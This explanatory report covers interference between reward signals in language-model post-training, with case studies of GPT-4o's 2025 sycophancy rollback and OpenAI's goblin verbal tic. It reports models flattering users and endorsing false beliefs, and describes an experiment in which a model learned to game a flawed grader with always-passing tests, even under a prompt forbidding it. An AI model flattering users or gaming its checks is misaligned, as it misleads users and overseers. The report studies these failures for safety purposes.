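# Interference between reward signals optimized jointly in one post-training run

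## How several rewards are combined in one training run

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually want several things from a model, so they use several scores, called rewards, at once, such as for correctness, helpfulness, safety, length and tone. All of these rewards change the same weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. Interference occurs when training on one reward changes behavior that developers meant another reward to govern.

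### From prompt to update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a public account of how the company updates ChatGPT, describes two stages of training. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good responses, then train it with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained for 10,400 steps and generated 16 responses to each question. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

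A reward signal is any score that a model is trained to raise. The simplest kind is a verifiable reward, a score computed by a rule. The rule might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on code. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common scheme for code, which gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, along with variants that give partial credit.

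Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses for qualities that no rule can check, such as whether a letter of condolence is kind. This model usually takes the place of human judges. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, after an earlier DeepSeek model had picked the better response in each pair. It trained another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Many developers also use AI judges, which are general language models that grade responses against written criteria.

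Reward models apply to more tasks than rules do, but are less reliable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only verifiable rewards because a program could check the responses to every training prompt, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, combines a reward model with a length penalty. It cautions that the reward model's scores are unbounded and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

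### Turning several scores into one

The update needs a single number for each response. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum, which the literature calls linear scalarization:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Developers typically combine rewards by giving each one a weight and adding them up. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a large reasoning model, gives an example. The total reward is the task reward, plus 0.5 times a reward for reasoning in English, minus 0.25 times a length penalty. The language reward starts at 1 and drops by 0.005 for each non-English word. The length penalty is the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the fraction of attempts that solve the problem, so long reasoning is penalized more on easy problems.

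For a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, and responses of half the maximum length, a correct response entirely in English scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The same response with 100 non-English words in its reasoning scores 1.15, and a wrong response in English scores 0.4. With these weights, correctness affects the total much more than language does, but language still has some effect.

Most of the runs discussed below then use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. It converts each total into an advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than the others in its group:

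Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / s

The divisor s is the group's sample standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a mathematics problem, and two rewards of equal weight score them, one for a correct answer and one for the requested format.

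| Response | Correct | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.22 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |

The four summed rewards have a mean of 1 and squared deviations of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Dividing the total of 2 by three (one less than the number of responses) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of s ≈ 0.816, so the two responses that differ from the mean have normalized rewards of ±1/0.816 ≈ ±1.22. Response B is correct but receives no reinforcement, the same as response C, which is wrong but tidy. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes summing the rewards before normalizing as the standard approach, but shows that it discards information about the separate rewards.

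### Same response or different prompts

Developers can combine several rewards in one run in two ways. They can apply all the rewards to the same response, as in the table, or they can apply different rewards to different prompts. For example, they might score answers to mathematics problems for correctness and advice for helpfulness.

Real runs often mix the two. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, each general query belonged to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and received only the matching reward. Reasoning problems had rule-based rewards. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, which applied to every prompt. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mixture for LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. The rewards for mathematics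 and coding prompts combined correctness with length. Those for instruction-following prompts combined rule-based checks with a rubric, and those for writing prompts combined length, a reward model and a rubric.

If each prompt has its own reward, no response has to satisfy two competing scores. The rewards can still interfere with each other, because every update changes the same weights.

### Three routes of interference

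In this report, "interference" can be helpful or harmful. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use a narrower term, "cross-objective interference", for training that improves some objectives while others degrade. The three routes described next are this report's own division, not an established taxonomy. They make the later cases easier to compare, and a single run can contain all three.

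In combined scoring, adding or normalizing rewards changes how much influence each one has. Suppose a correctness reward of 0 or 1 is added to a reward-model score from 0 to 10. A correct response that the reward model scores at 4 totals 5, while a wrong but appealing response scored at 7 totals 7, so training reinforces the wrong answer. The reward model outweighs correctness here because its scale is larger, although nobody chose that priority.

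Bai and colleagues derive how GRPO weights rewards that are added together. They write each reward as r = μ + σz, where μ is its mean, σ its standard deviation and z a standardized score. Subtracting the group mean from the summed rewards removes the μ terms and leaves the sum of the σz terms. Each standardized reward is therefore weighted by its own σ, whatever the developers intended. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reward model's score has a standard deviation of 5, the reward model counts ten times as much.

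These effective weights also change during training. A reward of 0 or 1 has its largest spread when half the responses succeed, and none when all of them do. Once a model reliably solves a problem, correctness stops affecting the advantages for that problem, and the other rewards determine which responses are reinforced. Correlation between rewards also matters, because two rewards that rise and fall together count the same quality twice, while two that move in opposite directions partly cancel.

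Rewards can also interfere through selection among responses, even when the totals are exactly what the developers wanted. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so the update reinforces everything the high-scoring responses have in common, including properties that did not contribute to the score. Suppose that a model's correct answers to physics questions tend to sound more certain than its wrong ones. Rewarding correctness then makes the model sound more certain, even if another reward is meant to keep its tone modest. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call such a property a hitchhiker trait and derive an equation for how it spreads from one training step to the next.

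Transfer across prompts occurs when an update made on one kind of prompt changes the model's answers to another kind. For instance, a reward for terse solutions to math problems might shorten the model's answers to questions about a medical diagnosis, even though that reward was never applied to medical prompts.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a formal account of why this can happen. For a small update, the change in the model's output on one prompt is a sum of contributions from all the training responses. Each contribution depends on the reward that the response earned and on how similar the model's internal features and gradients are for the two contexts. If the similarity were zero, nothing would transfer. Tomihari measured one component of this similarity, the alignment between internal feature vectors for different samples, where 1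 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It averaged 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, which is high for samples that were not chosen to resemble each other. When features align like this, one part of the update pushes hardest toward the rewarded token whatever the context. The other part, which depends on gradients, can tell contexts apart better, so the measurement shows that transfer is possible but not how much occurs.

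Developers sometimes add a reward because they want its effects to transfer beyond the prompts it is applied to. In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI mixed a small fraction of prompts that rewarded beneficial traits, such as honesty and fairness, into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. It compared the result with models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The gains extended across a suite of more than 50 evaluations that OpenAI had chosen to differ from the training set.

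### What interference is not

A single badly specified reward can produce the same symptoms as interference between rewards. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes runs that rewarded a model only for making statements its sources supported. Within a few steps, the responses became much shorter, because the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences is to write fewer sentences. Versions of the reward that also scored content kept the model's coverage of each question closer to its starting level.

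But the two problems can occur together. Suppose one reward favors short answers, and a completeness reward has been offsetting that flaw. If a developer adds a third reward that dilutes the completeness reward, the short answers return because of how the rewards are combined. The developer can check the suspect reward by training on it alone. If the model still gives short answers, that reward is itself flawed, even if the other rewards contribute to the problem.

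An unavoidable trade-off, in which no policy could satisfy both goals, can also look like interference. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the Pareto front is the set of achievable policies that cannot gain on one measure without losing on the other. *EvoPref* (2026) reports some policies with helpfulness above 0.85 and harmlessness of 0.76, and others with helpfulness of 0.72 and harmlessness above 0.95. Neither kind is better on both measures, so the choice between them depends on priorities. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, point out that different users want different trade-offs, and they train a single model to produce any trade-off along the front.

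A trade-off could not explain a run that ended at 0.72 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, because both kinds of policy just described match or beat it on each measure. In practice, though, nobody knows where the true front lies. A measured front contains only the best policies that some method has found so far, so a loss that looks unavoidable may disappear under better training.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on agents that reason while input is still arriving, trained a model on pairs of answers in which the quieter one counted as better. Performance on questions that require several linked steps fell by nearly a third, because the terser of two correct answers is usually less thorough and the preference for quiet applied to every type of question. A second run, which used a different training algorithm and a reward with terms that depended on the type of question, improved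 all four measures, including performance on multi-step questions. The comparison shows that the loss was avoidable, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Lu and Jiang reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of experiments. They found interference even between objectives that were not fundamentally in conflict, and the same training improved some models on every objective but made others worse.

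### The rewards in a current run

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape a model's final behavior. These sets have since become large. Microsoft AI lists the following reward signals for the helpfulness and safety part of its 2026 run.

| Goal | What scores the response |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | Rule-based checks, an AI judge for each rubric item, and a reward model |
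| Safety | AI judges for policy compliance, degree of engagement and tone, plus a reward model |
| Honesty | An AI judge for factual accuracy and confidence |
| Style | AI judges grading from 0 to 2, plus a reward model |

The general terms for language and length apply in addition to these. Some rewards correct others. For instance, AI judges tended to make responses longer and more heavily formatted, so Microsoft AI used the reward model and verifiable rewards to counter this.

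Microsoft AI also found that simply adding the scores would let the one with the largest magnitude dominate, regardless of its importance. The risk was clearest for safety. In an audit of training responses, the reward model, which learned from human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy. A weighted average could therefore reward an unsafe response for being well written.

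The company replaced addition with two kinds of rule. For some prompts, a less important reward takes effect only when all the responses in a group tie on the more important one. For others, a gate gives any response that violates the safety policy the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. Bai and colleagues use a softer gate for LongCat-Flash. When a response scores below 0.5 on its rubric, the reward model's score is capped at the rubric score, so a polished response cannot make up for a missed requirement. These rules determine which reward takes priority within a single response, but an update on a safety prompt can still change how the model answers a question about cooking.

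## A user-feedback reward and sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy and candor. The company had added a reward based on users' ratings of responses. OpenAI concluded that this reward and several other changes had together weakened an older reward that limited sycophancy. If so, the incident was a case of combined scoring.

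### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could tell the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

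The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. For the feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had reason to think these ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately, then evaluates a model that combines them. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, but in its longer account of May 2, OpenAI wrote that together they had reduced the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward was based on users' ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly.

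### How small changes can reverse a ranking

OpenAI did not publish its rewards or weights, so this example uses invented numbers. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model can point out the flaws or praise the plan. The primary reward scores the candid answer 0.6 higher. The feedback reward scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher and has a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.48 toward flattery. Another change moves the total a further 0.2 toward flattery.

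| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 5% |
| Feedback reward only | 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12 | 35% |
| Other change only | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 12% |
| Both | 0.60 − 0.68 = −0.08 | 60% |

Neither change reverses the ranking alone, but together they do. The last column comes from a standard formula for training that raises reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to study this problem:

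π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the starting policy, r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward. With two possible answers, the odds of flattery are the starting odds multiplied by exp(−β × lead). The table is calculated for a model that starts out flattering half the time, with β = 5. A lead of 0.12 gives odds of exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.55, or a probability of 35%.

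The feedback reward therefore causes a lot of flattery well before it reverses the ranking. In this example, testing that change alone for sycophancy would have shown a rise from 5% to 35%. The change would have looked harmless only to a developer who wasn't measuring sycophancy.

OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used, but GRPO would make the reversal more important. If a group contains only these two answers, in any proportion, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the lead. A lead of 0.12 then produces the same advantages as a lead of 0.6, and a lead of −0.08 produces advantages of the same size with opposite signs. In practice, other differences between responses also affect the standard deviation, so a shrinking lead would still weaken the push toward candor.

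### Why user ratings can favor flattery

The example assumes that users' ratings reward flattery. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled, and they derive when a reward of any origin increases it. If training optimizes the reward only weakly, sycophancy rises when answers that endorse the belief receive a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

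Under stronger training, whether flattery increases depends on the averages of exp(βr) for flattering answers and corrections, which give extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections score higher on average, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 training reduces flattery. At β = 1 it increases flattery, because the average of exp(βr) is 2.91 for flattering answers and 2.72 for corrections. A reward that favors corrections on average can therefore still increase flattery if training is strong enough. The size of the shift also depends on how often the model flattered before training, and if it never endorsed a particular false belief, there are no such answers for training to amplify.

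Some evidence suggests that people reward flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

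Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the weight of a user-feedback reward. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a Love reaction (a heart), which only about 0.1% of responses receive. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

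| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The two versions trained on Love reactions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and the reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts. In some conversations, the version with the higher reward weight said "bye" at every turn. The reward model also penalized some justified refusals. Meta relied on the safety reward to correct this, but safety scores still fell in both versions.

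Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and they gave each reward its own set of prompts. Unlike in the invented example, the Love reward therefore could not outweigh helpfulness on a single response. The losses must have come from the shared model weights, or from the smaller share of training that went to helpfulness, which is how the researchers explain them. The experiment supports the more general point that even a modest weight on user reactions can weaken the behavior that other rewards are meant to protect.

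### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. No evaluation that informed launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that praises a bad plan would pass them.

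The company also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new reward, as well as side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, this would have looked like an improvement in the tests.

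At Meta, such a reward and such a test agreed closely. Across ten earlier models, the Love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. Of the three trained versions, the one that did best on Love reactions also lost 16% on helpfulness and kept saying goodbye. Usage data might not have helped OpenAI either, because Han and colleagues found that users who gave more thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to remain active a week or two later.

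Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. A New York Times investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

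OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B test results look good.

### How strong the evidence is

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It published no weights, no sycophancy score for the withdrawn model and no ablations, which are runs that leave out one change at a time. Eight runs would cover every combination of the three changes it named and show whether the changes did harm only together.

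OpenAI's two statements also differ in emphasis. In the first, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which could describe a single bad reward. It also described thumbs ratings as a routine part of training, so it is unclear how much more influence the update gave them. In the second, it blamed the combination of changes. A run that added only the feedback reward would help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has not reported one.

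The older reward may not have limited sycophancy very well either. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

Research on other models suggests that much sycophancy arises before any reward is applied. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.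 In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose most after a later stage of training with verifiable rewards.

These results do not contradict OpenAI's diagnosis, because they concern where a model's general level of sycophancy comes from, while the April incident was a sudden increase between two versions of the same model. Yang and colleagues also studied fixed sets of preferred and rejected responses, which may differ from live ratings by the people a model is flattering.

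Earlier work found that the effect depends on the reward model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while the tendency to mimic users' mistakes showed no clear trend. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that choosing the responses scored highest by the reward model Starling-RM made sycophancy less common. The paper suggests that this reward model, trained only on AI-generated preferences, may have avoided some human bias.

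### Rewarding against sycophancy directly

If other rewards favor flattery, a developer can add a counter-reward that penalizes it. In the invented example, the two changes together left the flattering answer 0.08 ahead. A penalty of 0.08 would make the two answers tie again and return the model to its starting flattery rate of 50%. Getting the rate back to 5% would take a penalty of 0.68, enough to cancel both changes.

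Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level while otherwise changing the trained policy as little as possible. Their measure counts agreement whether or not the user is right, so penalizing agreement on every prompt would also discourage the model from confirming true beliefs. The 2024 work on probes penalized sycophancy that a simple classifier detected in a model's internal activations. This reduced sycophancy further even with Starling-RM, which did not favor it.

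OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a reward signal that penalized sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company based this signal on sycophancy scores for the model's responses in conversations representative of real use. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

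These reductions are large, but they do not isolate the effect of the counter-reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The comparison also used a different version of GPT-4o from the one withdrawn in April, so the scores do not show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was. OpenAI does not say whether the test grader was independent of the training grader. If it was not, the test could miss the same sycophancy that the reward missed, as the A/B tests did in April.

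*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, argues that penalizing obvious flattery is an improvement in the short term but may eventually teach models to flatter in ways people do not notice. The published scores cannot show whether this has happened, because the grader might also miss subtle flattery and score those responses well.

### Side effects and later measurements

Many users disliked the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who missed the "warmth and understanding" of GPT-4o after OpenAI initially replaced its older models with GPT-5. When the data-labeling company Surge AI had evaluators compare the two models, 48% preferred GPT-4o, 43% preferred GPT-5 and 9% called it a tie. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reported that OpenAI soon adjusted GPT-5 and wrote that ChatGPT "should feel more approachable now".

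The counter-reward may have made GPT-5 colder, but none of this evidence separates its effect from that of the rest of GPT-5's training. The Surge AI result shows that the pressure toward sycophancy behind the April incident remained, because a reward built from those evaluators' choices would have slightly favored the more sycophantic model.

*OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The *Science* study, published the next month, found sycophancy in models from several developers. Lee reports that people endorsed users' actions 39% of the time, and that the 11 models studied did so 49 percentage points more often.

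OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that month. It reports tests of emotional reliance, mental health and hallucinations, but its safety sections give no sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's 0.052.

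## A personality reward that changed ChatGPT outside its own setting

Over several releases, OpenAI's GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the creatures also appeared in conversations without that prompt. The habit appears to have spread mainly through transfer across prompts, unlike the sycophancy incident, which involved rewards added together to score the same response.

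### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1, though the pattern may have begun earlier. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI has not published the underlying rates. The company did not find the increases alarming at the time.

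Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere: (66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78. Some of this difference came from the system prompt, which told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". People who choose such a personality may also ask more questions that lead to goblin mentions.

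The prompt could not easily explain why mentions kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its personality training, so it used its coding agent, Codex, to examine responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared how the reward signals had scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses containing neither word. Comparing responses to the same task matters because a fantasy story might mention goblins more often than an answer to a tax question and also score differently for unrelated reasons.

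The Nerdy reward stood out in OpenAI's audit, scoring responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Suppose two correct explanations of recursion differ mainly in that one features a goblin. A correctness reward scores both the same, so if the personality reward gives the goblin version 0.9 and the other 0.7, the personality reward determines which one training reinforces.

A reward with no preference would favor the creature words in about half the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor. If the datasets were independent, 16 or more would favor the words by chance about 1.3% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though one reward in an audit of dozens might reach that level by chance, because the breakdown by personality had already pointed to Nerdy.

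The audit does not show whether the reward favored the words themselves or playful metaphors, many of which happened to contain creatures. Rescoring the same responses with "goblin" changed to "nuisance" would help distinguish the two explanations. Training would make goblins more common either way, but if the reward favored the metaphors, goblins would be a hitchhiker trait of the kind that Soubki and colleagues' equation describes.

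### Why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI next tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings.

A simple model shows what equal relative growth could mean. Let p be the probability that a response mentions a goblin, and suppose training adds the same amount, Δ, to its log-odds under every prompt:

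log(p / (1 − p)) → log(p / (1 − p)) + Δ

This multiplies the odds by exp(Δ) in every setting. When p is small, the odds are almost equal to p, so the mention rate grows by nearly the same factor. The table applies this to 100,000 responses, using OpenAI's figures for Nerdy's share of responses and mentions. The starting rate of 2% under Nerdy and the tripling of the odds are invented, and each response contains at most one mention.

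| Setting | Responses | Rate before | Rate after | Mentions before | Mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 2% | 5.8% | 50 | 144 |
| All others | 97,500 | 0.026% | 0.077% | 25 | 75 |

The rate rises by 3.8 percentage points under the Nerdy personality and by only 0.05 points in other settings. Those settings still account for a third of the goblin mentions because most conversations take place in them.

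The Nerdy prompt only adds text to the start of the conversation, so the model's internal features are probably similar with and without it. In Tomihari's analysis, such similarity lets an update transfer from one prompt to another. Other rewards would stop the spread only if they happened to penalize goblins.

OpenAI's measurements fit this explanation, but something else in training could have raised mentions in both settings. To rule that out, OpenAI would need to repeat the run without the Nerdy reward and check whether mentions stayed flat, which it has not reported doing.

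Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, showed transfer across prompts more directly, with a different behavior. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flawed grader, which let the model earn full reward by writing a test function that always passed. Every training prompt described the model as a programmer. Before this training, the model never cheated in this way. Afterward, it cheated in 49.8% of responses under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it.

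In other experiments, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", with a different system prompt for each model. How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and in an average of 50.5% under other prompts. The habit spread much less with some other training prompts.

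The researchers explain this with the idea of a default persona, which is how a model behaves unless a system prompt changes it. They propose that this persona also influences the model's behavior under every other prompt. If a training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes the part they share, and the habit spreads to other prompts. The habit spreads less when the persona is further from the default.

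To test this, they measured how far each system prompt shifted the model's average internal activations from their values with no system prompt. They compared this distance with narrowness, which is a behavior's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Across 15 prompts and four behaviors, the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. As the theory predicts, behaviors trained under prompts further from the default tended to stay more confined to those prompts.

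They also tested which parts of the input the habit depended on. In models with a contained goblin habit, restoring the original activations at the system prompt removed much of the behavior. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, restoring them at the marker that opens the assistant's turn had the larger effect. That marker appears in every conversation, which may help explain why the behavior spread so widely.

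Narrowness measures a difference in percentage points, so it can suggest a different conclusion from OpenAI's comparison of relative growth. In the invented example, the gap between Nerdy and the other settings widens from about 2 points to 5.7, even though mentions roughly triple in both. A developer who looked only at that gap might conclude that the goblin mentions were confined to the Nerdy setting.

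### Reuse of outputs as training data

Direct transfer happens within a reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that passes through training data. Rewarding a playful style makes mentions of goblins more common in the model's responses, and developers then use some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in an example, whether or not any reward favored it, so the examples can carry the habit into later training even without the Nerdy reward.

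This loop could explain why the habit grew from one model to the next. Suppose the first model mentions goblins in 0.1% of responses before reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning triples the rate in every model. If each model's outputs set the starting rate for the next, the first three models will finish training at 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.7%. If each model instead started from clean examples, at 0.1%, all three would finish at 0.3%.

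OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The habit had clearly outlasted the Nerdy personality, the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

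It is less clear that the reused data caused the increase. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so its own reinforcement learning may have included the Nerdy reward. OpenAI did not report how many examples contained creatures or how many came from Nerdy conversations. Filtering the examples while keeping the reward, and then removing the reward while keeping the examples, would have shown how much each contributed.

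Fine-tuning may also affect how far later habits spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained models to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained them on a second behavior under other prompts. When the second behavior was also goblin mentions, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, partly because the first stage had already taught the models to mention goblins everywhere. When the second behavior was sycophancy, narrowness still fell from 20.7 to 7.4. If OpenAI's models work similarly, creature examples in ordinary conversations could have made the effects of later personality training spread further. Both stages used supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rewards.

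### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. This fits the earlier breakdown, in which Nerdy produced two-thirds of all mentions. Retiring the prompt did not change the model's weights, so it could not remove the habit from other settings. To do that, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.

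These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees tested it in Codex, they immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction banned "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that lets users start Codex without the ban.

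An instruction can suppress a habit but may not remove it entirely. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests accepted all of them with no system prompt and 26.2% when a system prompt told it to refuse. Before fine-tuning, it accepted none in either case.

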